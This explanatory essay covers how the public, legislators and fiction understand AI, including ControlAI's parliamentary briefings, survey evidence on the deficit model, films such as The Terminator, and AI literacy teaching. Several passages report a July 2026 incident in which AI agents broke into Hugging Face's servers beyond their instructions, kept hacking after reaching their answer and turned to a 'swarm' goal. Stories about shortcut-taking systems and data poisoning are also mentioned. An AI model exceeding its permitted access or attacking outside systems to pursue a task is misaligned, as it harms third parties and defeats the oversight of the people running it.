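Some parliamentarians suspect that technology executives exaggerate the danger to attract investment. García Martínez calls this a fair concern but answers that others give the same warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google to speak freely, and some employees of AI companies were willing to give up valuable shares.

These examples are good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but sincere experts can be wrong. In 2016, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still needed radiologists in 2021. A frightening announcement can also advertise a product. OpenAI called the July incident a "warning shot" and described its models in the same text as "powerful, persistent, and collaborative".

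The break-in itself can't be dismissed this way. Hugging Face reported it four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents, and a victim has no reason to advertise its attacker. Someone can accept that the incident happened and still doubt forecasts of human extinction, which depend on further arguments about how capable AI will become and whether developers can control it.

### What legislators know

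ControlAI's accounts are among the few descriptions of how legislators talk about AI in private. Between late 2024 and May 2025, García Martínez briefed more than 70 members of the British Parliament and the devolved legislatures. García Martínez estimated that 80–85% were only somewhat familiar with AI and had mostly used chatbots occasionally for simple tasks, such as help with a speech. One staff member said that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes".

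Lack of time probably explains more of parliamentarians' misunderstanding of AI than lack of interest does. An MP typically has three to five staff, who mostly handle constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have none. Many parliamentarians welcomed the chance to ask what they called silly questions.

By February 2026, there had been 140 introductory briefings, 126 with parliamentarians and 14 with only their staff. García Martínez also quotes an American campaigner who met a member of Congress unaware that people can't simply read how a language model works, and the director of a congressional district office who wanted help explaining what a data centre is.

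These are the impressions of ControlAI, a campaign group that wants binding regulation and a ban on superintelligence. Because it offers briefings, it has an interest in finding that lawmakers need them. It did not test the parliamentarians, define "somewhat familiar", or compare their knowledge of AI with their knowledge of energy or medicine. Those who accepted a briefing may also differ from those who ignored the invitation. The account is still plausible, because the legislators it describes are much like the rest of the public.

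About a third of the first group agreed to support ControlAI's campaign, and more than 100 parliamentarians had done so by February 2026. It is hard to tell how much of this support reflects understanding. García Martínez advises campaigners to open with the list of Nobel Prize winners and chief executives who have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, rather than with the risk itself. Some parliamentarians remark that even Bill Gates is on the list. Trusting experts is sensible for legislators, who have to vote on many subjects, but it doesn't mean they can explain the risk themselves.

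### A bill about self-awareness

In the United States, Representative Brad Sherman of California has proposed a law about AI becoming a "creature" with its own objectives. According to a summary from his office, *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, the law would fund research and set up a programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. The programme would develop ways to monitor AI systems for self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation, self-replication and goals of their own, and to prevent these traits.

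The list mixes a question that nobody knows how to answer, whether an AI is self-aware in the sense of having an inner life, with several that researchers can test, such as whether an agent copies itself to another computer. The July agents show why the difference matters, because only the item about goals clearly applies to them. A perfect detector of consciousness might have found nothing, and a search for self-preservation would have missed the agents that volunteered for "permadeath". One agent described how their goal had changed: "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary."

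Sherman's office also gets some facts wrong. It says that Elon Musk and others called for a pause in 2023 because of the risk of self-aware AI, but their open letter warned about losing control and never mentioned self-awareness. The office also claims that there is virtually no research on keeping AI from developing its own objectives, but the leading laboratories have safety teams working on this, although it would be fair to say that companies spend far more on making AI more powerful.

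Sherman consulted Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, and the book's argument does not depend on AI being conscious, so ignorance is not the whole explanation. "Self-aware" may simply be the word voters recognise, partly from films such as *The Terminator*. The bill could still fund useful research if the agency spends most of the money on the items on the list that it can measure.

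### Would people worry less if they knew more?

Ng and Pinker's explanation is a version of the deficit model, the view that the public distrusts a technology mainly because it knows too little about it. Yudkowsky and Russell's explanation is nearly the opposite, that people would worry more if they knew more about AI.

Surveys give little support to the deficit model, the idea that people distrust science because they know too little about it. In 2008, Nick Allum and colleagues combined nearly 200 surveys from 40 countries and found that people who knew more scientific facts were only slightly more favourable to science. On contested subjects, knowledge can even increase disagreement. When Dan Kahan and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 Americans for a 2012 study, those who knew the most science were no more worried about climate change on average, and were more divided along cultural lines.

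The public also sometimes has good reasons for distrust. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, British scientists told sheep farmers in Cumbria that restrictions caused by radioactive fallout would last about three weeks. On some farms they lasted until 2012. The scientists had relied on data from a different kind of soil. Lessons in nuclear physics would not have restored the farmers' trust. The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed them and found that they knew things about their land that the scientists had overlooked.

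*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) is the best-known paper on this question for AI. Across seven studies, the researchers generally found that people who knew less about AI were more receptive to it, meaning more willing to use it. Most people expect the opposite, and all 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at better-informed customers. In one of the seven studies, 1,000 people took a 17-question quiz about AI and then rated several statements from 1 to 7.

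| What people rated | Average change with each extra right answer |
|---|---|
| Readiness to adopt AI products | −0.04 |
| AI seems magical | −0.13 |
| AI inspires awe | −0.14 |
| AI is capable | +0.07 |
| Fear of AI's effect on humanity | −0.09 |

People who knew less about AI were more afraid of it but also more willing to use it. Both sides of the debate can therefore find support in the results, Ng and Pinker in the fear and Yudkowsky and Russell in the willingness. The researchers attribute the willingness to a sense of magic. A program that can judge whether a joke is funny may impress someone who doesn't know how it could do that, but not someone who knows about pattern matching. For tasks that people don't think of as distinctively human, another of the studies found the reverse, with better-informed people more willing to use AI.

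These differences are small. Someone with five more right answers would score about 0.45 points lower on fear and 0.2 points lower on readiness. Careless answers could also produce part of the pattern. In a study of past use, average use was about 1.8 on a scale from 1 to 5, so anyone who clicked at random would have done badly on the quiz and looked like a heavy user. The researchers used attention checks, which should have removed some of these people but probably not all.

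Comparing experts with the public seems to support the deficit model. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024, and also questioned people who had written or presented work for AI conferences. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports a wide gap between the two groups' views.

| Opinion | AI experts | US adults |
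|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |

Experts differ from the public in more than knowledge. They chose to work on AI, often because they were excited about it, and many earn their living from it. So if experts view AI more favorably than the public does, that doesn't show that learning about AI makes people favor it. Experts and the public also both worried that the government would regulate AI too little.

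People can also be optimistic about AI's benefits and still fear disaster. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. An expert in that group could still tell Pew that AI's effect will probably be positive.

Americans have become more familiar with AI, but more of them expect it to harm society than to help it. In February 2026, 49% of American adults told Pew Research Center that they used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. Only 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, while 40% expected a negative effect and 31% an equal mixture. AI was advancing too quickly for 63% and too slowly for 2%. People were less pessimistic about AI's effect on their own lives, with 23% expecting it to be positive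 and 31% negative.

Young adults don't fit the deficit model well. In 2023, people under 30 were much more likely than older people to know how language models produce answers. In 2026, 48% of people under 30 expected AI to harm society, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over. This doesn't prove that knowledge causes worry, since young adults may have other reasons to worry. Many are looking for their first jobs, and they will live with the consequences of AI for longer.

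All of these results are correlations. Knowledge might change attitudes, but people who like AI might also read more about it, and age, education or occupation might affect both knowledge and attitudes. The direction of any effect could also depend on what people learn and what they already believed. For example, learning how training works might calm somebody who expects machines to hate us but alarm somebody who assumed that engineers write every rule.

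An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. ControlAI, for example, could have tossed a coin before each briefing to decide whether to begin with how developers train AI or with the list of famous names. A month later, it could have asked both groups how worried they were and whether they could explain why.

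## What does fiction get wrong about AI, and does it matter?

People watched AI characters in films long before they could chat with a language model. In *What Fiction Gets Wrong About AI* (2017), the novelist and computer scientist Zachary Mason sorted most of these characters into two types. In Frankenstein stories, the creation goes rogue, like Skynet, the military computer network in the *Terminator* films. In Pinocchio stories, it wants to become human, like Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. Many stories of both types also feature a single inventor and an AI with a body.

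### The machine that wakes up

In *The Terminator* (1984), Skynet sees humanity as a threat and attacks, first with nuclear weapons and then with metal robots that can pass for human. In *Terminator 2* (1991), a reprogrammed Terminator says that Skynet became self-aware at 2:14 a.m. and that his own brain is a neural-net processor, which was a good guess for 1991.

Training changes real neural networks gradually, but fiction often marks a clear before and after. Jo Lindsay Walton, in *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024), notes that stories do this with words such as "sentience", which few writers use consistently. In Holli Mintzer's "Tomorrow Is Waiting" (2011), a student accidentally creates a sentient Kermit the Frog for a class assignment. Her teacher thinks Kermit is close to sentient because he can answer questions that nobody programmed him for, which any modern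 chatbot can do. The student thinks Kermit is sentient in a different sense, and feels guilty about showing him off.

Fiction has been more accurate about AI rebelling than about AI becoming conscious. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 didn't need consciousness or hatred to go beyond their instructions. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, resembles them more than Skynet does. In Chang-Eppig's *Writing against Classical Evil AI*, an interview from December 2024, the novelist Erika Swyler says that HAL isn't insane and that fictional machines often turn "evil" because people gave them conflicting or impossible commands. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel, HAL has to hide the purpose of the mission from a crew he was built to inform truthfully. Many of the July agents also had a task that was impossible by the permitted method.

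Mason thought Skynet's motives were absurd. He compared an AI's interest in ruling the world to a person's interest in ruling the hard drives in a distant server farm, which might be useful but are "probably a problem you'd rather ignore". Nine years later, the July agents attacked a distant company's servers because the servers seemed useful. Mason was right that an AI needn't value power for its own sake, but that gives less protection than he implied.

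He also wrote that there had been "very close to zero progress" towards real AI, only old algorithms with far more data and computing power. That combination later produced today's language models. His guess that an AI would rather think about number theory looks better now, because AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in that field, in November 2026. However, the proof doesn't show that AI prefers number theory.

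### The machine that wants to be human

In Star Trek, the android Data's wish to be human is a lasting part of his character. A chatbot can produce a moving speech about the same wish because its training data is full of such speeches, but a different prompt will get the reply that it has no wishes.

Some stories that seem to be about modern AI describe ordinary software. In Catherynne Valente's *Silently and Very Fast* (2011), the AI says it can cry too, by choosing a "subroutine" to make the tears. A programmer would have had to write that subroutine. Nobody writes one for a language model, which learns sad language from its training data.

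Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun* (2021) comes closer to real AI. A scientist wants to open the "black box" of the robot Klara's mind. Walton finds this confused because Klara, unlike a neural network, can explain herself. But chatbots now explain themselves fluently, and researchers still have to look inside the network to check whether the explanations are true, so the scientist has a better reason to be curious than Walton allows.

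### The lone inventor and the robot body

In *Ex Machina* (2014), the head of a technology company builds a conscious robot at his remote house. In *Terminator 2*, the heroes try to prevent a nuclear war by destroying one engineer's work. In reality, several companies in more than one country train models by similar methods, so destroying one laboratory would mainly help its competitors. Training a leading model also takes a huge data centre, which governments can find and inspect far more easily than a lone inventor's workshop.

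Films give AI a body partly because an audience needs something to look at, and an actor is cheaper and more expressive than a rack of servers. But controlling a body is one of the things current AI does worst. The robot model π0.7 needed coaching to use an air fryer. The July agents did their damage without a body. Swyler told Chang-Eppig that she was irked by how "seamlessly" AI characters occupy bodies. In Swyler's novel *We Lived on the Horizon* (2025), an AI called Nix moves from a network of machines into a humanlike body and finds the sensations overwhelming.

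Fiction includes more kinds of AI than its most famous robots. *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of research on AI in science fiction, describes a study in which Hirotaka Osawa and colleagues classified 115 AIs from films. Besides humanlike characters, they found intelligent machines, helpers such as vehicles, and infrastructure.

### Stories that do better

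Walton looked mainly at short stories from the previous ten years and found that most of them ignore machine learning. Hugh Howey's "Machine Learning" (2018), for example, is about robots that build a space elevator and revolt. Walton chose the stories instead of drawing a random sample, so the article can't show what share of science fiction ignores machine learning. Some stories deal with machine learning without calling it AI. Their characters complain about "the algorithm" or "the platform", as in several episodes of *Black Mirror*.

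The table lists some better examples. Walton discusses the ones by Watts, Liu and Oram. Nautilus' *How Science Fiction Can Save Us* describes the plot of Ted Chiang's novella, and Gizmodo's *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral* describes *Europe 2031*, a scenario that members of the European Parliament have read.

| Work | What happens | What it gets right |
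|---|---|---|
| Peter Watts, "Malak" (2010) | A weapon with no self-awareness reinterprets its mission and attacks its own commanders | A system can turn on its operators without waking up |
| Ted Chiang, *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) | Owners spend years raising digital pets, and then the market turns | Behaviour comes from training, and the product depends on a company |
| Ken Liu, "50 Things Every AI Working with Humans Should Know" (2020) | An AI's advice includes a warning about machines that take shortcuts | A system can score well without doing what its developers wanted |
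| Stephen Oram, "Poisoning Prejudice" (2023) | Somebody uploads pictures of petty crime so that the police send more help to the area | People can steer a system by changing its data |
| *Europe 2031* (2026) | Hackers with AI overwhelm Europe's outdated defences | AI can do harm on behalf of people, with no robots involved |

Even critics find it hard to judge whether fiction about AI is accurate. In Jeff Hewitt's "The Big Four vs. ORWELL" (2023), a language model has a "lossless lexicon" containing every written work it has received. Walton objects that many readers already believe this about real models, so the story reinforces a mistake. Walton is right about most texts, but researchers have since recovered nearly all of a *Harry Potter* novel from a commercial model, so Hewitt's invention is less far-fetched than it looked.

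### Why writers don't have to explain infection

A pandemic film can show a man cough into his hand and then press a lift button, and the audience will know what happens next without being told. Many viewers probably think that antibiotics would cure him, but they can follow the scene because they know that diseases spread. Similarly, people who couldn't define gravity can see that a character hanging from a cliff is in danger.

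A writer who gives an AI a human character gets a complete set of motives that the audience already understands. Viewers can follow "it wants to be free" without explanation because they have all wanted something. A film about the July break-in, by contrast, would have to explain what a sandbox is, how a scorer works and why agents that had already calculated the answer kept hacking.

Even writers who try to avoid this find it difficult. Watts repeatedly says that the weapon in "Malak" feels nothing, but as Walton points out, he also writes that it hesitated and that it "lets the imposter think it has succeeded". Without such verbs, a writer would have to explain at length what the software is doing each time the weapon acts.

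Chelsea Ennen (2026), in *How to Write Science Fiction in the Age of AI*, advises authors to set up AI for their readers as carefully as they would set up a spaceship with artificial gravity. Otherwise, a reader who meets a far-future ChatGPT with an independent personality may wonder when it developed one. The comparison is helpful, but gravity will still work the same way after a novelist has spent three years on a book, while a chatbot that was realistic at the start may be out of date.

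### Stories about people

Many writers aren't trying to explain AI. In an interview by Julien Crockett (2025), *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem*, Chiang says that philosophical questions motivate most of his stories, and that "fiction is not an engineering project". Faster-than-light travel is impossible, but a story that includes it can still treat the universe as something people can understand by careful observation. Similarly, it doesn't matter much whether anyone could build the digital pets in Chiang's novella, because he needs them to ask what people owe to a being they have raised.

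AI characters have stood for people since at least 1920, when Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* introduced the word "robot" and showed artificial workers in revolt. In Annalee Newitz's "The Blue Fairy's Manifesto" (2020), a drone recruits factory robots to a rebellion, much as an organiser might recruit workers to a union. An accurate account of how developers train a neural network would not improve either story. Pintér cites Isabella Hermann, who argues that people should read fictional AI as drama and metaphor but suspects that they often mistake it for real AI.

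This is a good defence of the stories, but it doesn't cover what their writers say about real systems. Chiang told Crockett in January 2025 that language models reason no more than a telephone switchboard did, and that he saw no good evidence that they would become reliable. Less than two years later, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. He was more convincing about feelings. A printer that can print "Baby don't hurt me" on a bumper sticker is not in pain, and making it faster brings it no closer to pain.

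Chiang also warned that an AI could do harm by obeying the wrong people, a danger that most stories about rebellion leave out. He asked Crockett to imagine an AI that is owned by ExxonMobil and does exactly what the company says.

### What pupils learned from *The Core*

The best-known classroom study of whether a film can change people's beliefs about science is about geology. In *The Core* (2003), the Earth's core stops turning, the magnetic field fails, and a crew must take nuclear bombs to the centre of the planet. According to Salon's *How this laughable sci-fi flick embarrassed Hollywood into doing better science* (2023), a scientist's criticism upset the director, who thought the film was accurate. The film later helped inspire the Science & Entertainment Exchange, which promotes better science in films and television.

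*The Impact of Science Fiction Film on Student Understanding of Science* (Michael Barnett, Heather Wagner and colleagues, 2006) studied 82 pupils, aged about 13 or 14, who had the same teacher. All five of her classes spent four weeks on the structure of the Earth. Three classes (50 pupils) then watched *The Core*, while the other two (32 pupils) finished their coursework. All the pupils took a 19-question test before and after. About two weeks after the unit ended, the researchers interviewed 38 of them and scored their answers from 0 to 4.

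| Question | Watched *The Core* | Did not watch |
|---|---|---|
| Test: is the Earth's centre solid, liquid or gas? | 64% right | 94% right |
| Test: which picture shows the inside of the Earth? | 74% right | 91% right |
| Test: what causes the magnetic field? | 94% right | 81% right |
| Interview: what does the magnetic field do? | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Interview: what causes the magnetic field? | 3.9 | 3.0 |

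The film taught pupils both correct and incorrect science. Its hero correctly explains that moving liquid metal in the outer core generates the Earth's magnetic field, and pupils who had seen the film explained this better than those who had not. He then wrongly claims that microwaves from the Sun would burn the Earth if the field vanished, and sets fire to a peach to demonstrate. The field deflects charged particles but does not stop microwaves. Several pupils believed him, and one explained that he had been right about the inside of the Earth, "so I guess I thought that was right too".

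The groups differed less on the written test than the table suggests, because most of the other 16 questions showed no real difference. With 19 questions, at least one is likely to reach statistical significance by chance, although a gap of 30 percentage points is larger than chance usually produces. The study covered one school, and nobody checked what the pupils believed a year later. The pupils also saw the film in a science lesson, where they had good reason to expect it to be accurate. People who watch *Terminator 2* at home don't have that reason, but the script similarly mixes a correct term, "neural net", with a fictional account of a machine becoming self-aware.

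### Do films change what people think about AI?

A common complaint about the campaign to ban autonomous weapons is that activists frighten the public by calling the weapons "killer robots". The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this in a 2013 survey, then published the results in 2018 and summarised them in Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about the weapons, using either "killer robots" or a neutral term at random. Half of the sample answered questions about science fiction films first, to bring the films to mind, and the other half answered them afterwards.

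Neither the name nor the reminder made a significant difference overall. With about 500 people in each group, the experiment could have missed an effect smaller than about six percentage points, but not a large one. Few people mentioned science fiction when they explained their opposition in their own words.

People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons. But they weren't randomly assigned to watch it, and people who already distrust machines may enjoy stories about machines that go wrong, so this isn't evidence that the films caused their opposition. The questions were asked in random order, which provides somewhat better evidence. Among the keenest viewers, those who had just answered questions about films were even more opposed, so the reminder seems to have affected them. Pintér adds that people who had seen frightening series such as *The Terminator* were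 more likely to oppose the weapons than people who had seen hopeful ones such as *Star Trek*.

Later surveys give mixed evidence on whether science fiction is linked to fear of AI. Pintér reports that Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee found a moderate link among 1,541 Americans in 2015. In a 2022 study, Paul Brewer and colleagues found that watching science fiction did not by itself predict support for AI. Fans who followed technology news were more supportive, and fans who often talked about technology were less so.

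Stories can also improve people's attitudes toward robots. In *How multimodal narrative and visual representations of human-like service robots shape attitudes* (2025), participants read short stories and watched videos about humanlike service robots. Their negative attitudes fell by about 0.4 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. But a short video about a helpful robot is closer to an advertisement than to a feature film. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have randomly assigned people to watch an AI film and then measured their beliefs about real AI.

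*Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) examines what people can imagine about AI, using interviews with 60 students in Budapest, none of whom studied science or engineering. Half were interviewed before ChatGPT existed and half in 2024–25. Asked to describe a very bad future with AI, the students gave vivid answers, often starting with *The Terminator*. One said only "Like the Matrix!" Their good futures had better hospitals and schools but little detail. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction, so people evidently pick up its plots without seeking them out.

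*Instant Futures* (2025) reports a similar imbalance in stories that students wrote over four years. Almost 80% of the undesirable futures contained something from science fiction, compared with 20% of the desirable ones. Vicsek and Pinter think a shortage of hopeful stories limits what people can plan for. That may be true, but disasters are also easier to describe than gradual improvements, even without the influence of films.

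Fiction seems to give people examples of AI more than beliefs about it. The students usually expected milder versions of the problems in the films, and when Pew asked Americans what technology AI brings to mind, only 8% named robots or science fiction.

### Does the Terminator help?

In December 2023, Sam Altman complained that when OpenAI started, every article about it "used the same Terminator photo". Reason's *The Terminator* (2024) quotes him and argues that the films may harm the public's view of AI. The Associated Press also illustrated *AI might be watching you* (2026), a list of AI films and series, with a photograph of Arnold Schwarzenegger next to a robot, though such a picture is more relevant to a list of films than to a news story.

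People who promote AI dislike the image because it is frightening, while many who warn about AI find it silly and unhelpful, since a listener who laughs at the robot may think they have answered the warning. The military analyst Paul Scharre, quoted by ICDS (2018), an Estonian research centre, wondered whether people would fear autonomous weapons if James Cameron had not made the Terminator films. Young and Carpenter's survey suggests that most people would still fear them.

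In a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to discussing *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* as if they were cases from history. Storytellers choose events because they are exciting, and each detail they add makes the whole story less likely. If a story depends on five independent events, each with a 50% chance, the chance of all five happening is about 3%. Yudkowsky also warned about people who know that a film is fiction but use it as a starting point. They correct for the obvious exaggerations but still end up discussing a war between humans and robots, instead of asking what they would expect if the film had never been made.

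The same argument works against people who dismiss a risk because it sounds like a film. Films about pandemics and asteroids don't make either less likely. Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares includes an invented story about an AI called Sable. This is consistent with his essay as long as the story only illustrates the argument, though readers may remember the story better than the argument, as Barnett's pupils remembered the peach.

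People can also blame films to avoid an argument. Pintér describes research by Jenny Kitzinger, who found that scientists attributed the public's fears to science fiction, which let them dismiss those fears without asking whether they were reasonable.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the most recent evidence, describes tests in which separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions to messages about AI risk. Liberals found the July message, which cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face break-in and acknowledged that the subject sounded like science fiction. Participants then found the future risks much more plausible, and they brought up *2001*,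 *I, Robot*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek* themselves.

Engagious attributes most of the change to the real incident. That seems likely, but Engagious altered several parts of the message at once, so the effect of mentioning science fiction is unknown. It also doesn't report group sizes, and it was looking for messages that would win support for regulation. At most, the tests suggest that a familiar film can help people understand a danger once they have a real example of it.

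The films are much less useful for recognising the next example, because anyone at OpenAI watching for a machine to declare war on humanity would have had no reason to worry about folders with strange names.

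## Can AI be taught as physics and biology are?

Schools have taught physics and biology for more than a century, and for the last few decades researchers have measured what students learn. Many students pass physics courses while keeping the wrong ideas they started with, and lessons about AI could have the same problem.

### What students learn from physics lectures

The best-known measure is the Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice test whose wrong answers are common misconceptions. In a question of this style, students choose which forces act on a ball thrown straight up, after it leaves the hand and ignoring air resistance. The right answer is gravity alone. A tempting wrong answer adds an upward force that gradually runs out, which fits the everyday idea that a moving object carries its push with it.

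With five options per question, random guessing would score 20%. *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods* (Hake, 1998) says that people who think entirely in everyday terms may score lower, because the test's designers based the wrong answers on interviews with students.

Richard Hake, a physicist at Indiana University, collected results from 62 introductory courses at high schools, colleges and universities. Some classes knew far more than others at the start, so he compared them by normalised gain, the share of the possible improvement that a class achieved:

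normalised gain = (after − before) / (100 − before)

If a class averages 40% before the course and 55% after it, the gain is 15/60, or 0.25. A class that goes from 70% to 85% also improves by 15 points, but its gain is 15/30, or 0.5, because it had less left to learn.

| | Traditional courses | Interactive courses |
|---|---|---|
| Number of courses | 14 | 48 |
| Number of students | 2,084 | 4,458 |
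| Average normalised gain | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Final score of a class that starts at 40% and makes the average gain | 54% | 69% |

Traditional courses relied on lectures, lab work with step-by-step instructions, and exams that students could pass by applying standard procedures. In interactive courses, students worked through ideas themselves and got immediate feedback from classmates or teachers. Every traditional course had a gain below 0.3, and none of the 62 courses reached 0.7.

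Hake gathered his data by asking for it at talks and on mailing lists, so successful interactive courses are probably overrepresented. He thought many poor results from traditional courses were missing too, because teachers found them embarrassing. He also did not assign teachers to methods at random, so keener teachers may have chosen the newer methods. But an earlier study he describes compared four professors who lectured in very different styles, and their students learned about equally little.

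Later research supports the main result. *Secondary Analysis of Teaching Methods in Introductory Physics* (2016) reports that researchers had repeatedly found a large advantage for interactive teaching and that about ten times as much data had appeared since Hake's study. *Dominant misconceptions and alluvial flows between Engineering and Physical Science students* (2024) cites an average gain of 22% for traditional lecture courses, almost the same as Hake's figure.

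Interactive teaching does not always work well. Seven of Hake's 48 interactive courses had gains below 0.3. He found that the likely reasons included instructors with little training in the new methods, students who got no credit for taking the activities seriously, and exams that hardly tested the concepts. Schools that add AI to their lessons could easily repeat all three mistakes.

### Old intuitions under right answers

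Students who learn the right answer may still keep the wrong one. Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel tested this in *Ghosts of Theories Past* (2011) by timing 65 undergraduates as they judged 200 statements true or false. The students had to answer as quickly as they could without sacrificing accuracy. Science and a child's intuitive theory gave the same answer for half of the statements and different answers for the other half.

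| Topic | Science and intuition agree | Science and intuition disagree | Right when they agree | Right when they disagree | Extra time when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matter | "Rocks are composed of matter" | "Air is composed of matter" | 90% | 61% | 0.40 s |
| Living things | "Fish are alive" | "Coral is alive" | 94% | 71% | 0.52 s |
| Astronomy | "The moon revolves around the Earth" | "The Earth revolves around the sun" | 83% | 66% | 0.24 s |
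| Evolution | Humans descend from tree-dwelling creatures | Humans descend from sea-dwelling creatures | 72% | 47% | 0.17 s |
| Mechanics | "A moving bullet loses speed" | "A moving bullet loses height" | 78% | 50% | 0.15 s |

The percentages and times cover all the statements on a topic, not just the examples. A student who guessed would score 50%, so the students did no better than chance on evolution and mechanics when science and intuition disagreed.

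Some of the hesitation may have come from ambiguous statements rather than childhood ideas. The researchers marked "Fire is composed of matter" as false, but a flame contains hot gas and soot, so a chemist might hesitate too. Ambiguity can't explain the whole pattern, because students were more accurate on the intuitive statements in all ten topics, and many of the difficult statements, such as the one about air, are clear. A larger version of the study tested 150 students, according to Scientific American.

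Teaching helps people choose the right answer but does not make it come naturally. Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, gave 138 undergraduates a seven-minute tutorial on either life or matter. Each tutorial explained the science and addressed the usual mistake. The one on life, for example, pointed out that algae are alive although they don't seem to move, while comets move but are not alive. The students' accuracy on counterintuitive statements in the subject they had studied rose from 81% to 92%. They also answered faster, but their speed improved just as much in the subject they had not studied, so that gain came from practice. They took the second test right after the tutorial, and the improvement in accuracy may have faded later.

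Shtulman and Young describe earlier work in which even science professors were slower and less accurate on counterintuitive statements, although many of the statements were outside their fields.

Some wrong ideas about AI may be easier to correct than wrong ideas about physics, because most people who think a chatbot searches a database have probably not thought about it much. But the habit of treating anything that talks as a person is much older than chatbots and may be as hard to change as intuitive physics. If so, even a well-taught student may trust a chatbot's confident tone when tired and in a hurry, and would benefit from a habit of checking references as well as from knowing why chatbots invent them.

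### Training a small language model

A Finnish study applied the interactive approach to AI. *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (Pope and Tedre, 2026) describes the Little Language Machine, a tool that lets students train a language model in a web browser on their own laptops. Its models have a few million weights, compared with billions in a large commercial model. The smallest model predicts one character at a time.

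The participants were first-year students in a compulsory introductory computing course at a Finnish university, and the course had not yet covered machine learning. The study took a week:

1. Students explained in their own words how and why language models sometimes produce wrong or nonsensical text.
2. For homework, they chose a collection of text, such as children's stories or Shakespeare, and a model size.
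3. They trained the model and watched its output change from random characters to more coherent text, usually within minutes.
4. They wrote short reflections on what had changed and why.
5. They answered the original questions again.

The researchers sorted the explanations of the 162 students who completed every stage and agreed to take part. The number of misconceptions, such as the idea that the model had searched the web badly or mistranslated from English into Finnish, fell from 37 to 10. The share of students who blamed the training data rose from 13% to 38%.

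That is a large change for one piece of homework, but the new explanations were not always better than the old ones. Students often wrote that the model had too little training data or too little training, which was true of the tiny model they had just trained. Some may have applied the same explanation to commercial chatbots. It is only part of the reason chatbots invent references, since they still do so after being trained on trillions of tokens.

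Some of the answers that counted as misconceptions may have been reasonable. The question was about language models, so it was fair to mark "it searched badly" as wrong, but a student thinking of a chatbot with web search could have meant something true. Other students blamed the prompt or said only that the model had "hallucinated", which names the problem without explaining it.

The study had no control group, so nobody knows how much the answers would have changed if students had spent the week reading an article or had answered the same questions twice. The researchers also did not test the students again months later. They measured explanations rather than behaviour, so the study can't show whether the students became more likely to check a chatbot's claims.

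The two studies do not show that doing works better than watching, because they measured different things. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, a short video about how language models work did not lower people's ratings of AI's mental capacities. But a student can learn that errors come from training data and still think that the model reasons.

### Testing what people know about AI

Physics teachers learned how little their lectures achieved only because they had a good test. Researchers have started to build similar tests of how well people understand AI. In 2023, Marie Hornberger and colleagues published one for university students, with 30 multiple-choice questions and a sorting task. In 2024, Yueqiao Jin and colleagues published a 20-question test on generative AI. Scores on it predicted students' performance on chatbot tasks better than their own ratings of their skill did. This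 is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how well they understand AI.

The Searchlight question about what an AI system does when it responds already resembles a question from the Force Concept Inventory, since its wrong answers include beliefs that many people hold. A longer test could cover other errors in the same way. Here is an invented example:

A chatbot with no access to the web cites an article that does not exist. What is the most likely reason?

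- Its database contains a false entry.
- A programmer made a mistake in its code.
- It produced text that resembles a typical reference.
- It knew that it had no answer and wanted to hide this.
- It follows a script that contains the reference.

Without the words "with no access to the web", the right answer would depend on the product, and a new feature could make the question out of date.

### What schools plan to teach

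On 18 June 2026, the European Commission and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, presented a framework for teaching AI in primary and secondary schools. It has 19 competences in four groups (European Commission, *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners*). More than 2,000 people from over 100 countries commented on the 2025 draft (Rowe, 2026, *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*). Teachers are supposed to fit the material into existing subjects, because the people consulted did not want a new one.

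The OECD and European Union's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026) is a framework mostly about using AI and judging its output. Its first three groups contain 15 competences. One is to describe how AI systems perform tasks while clearing up common misconceptions, and another is to compare how different systems operate. The rest cover matters such as bias, energy use, copyright and when to use AI at all. The fourth group is about how people shape AI systems.

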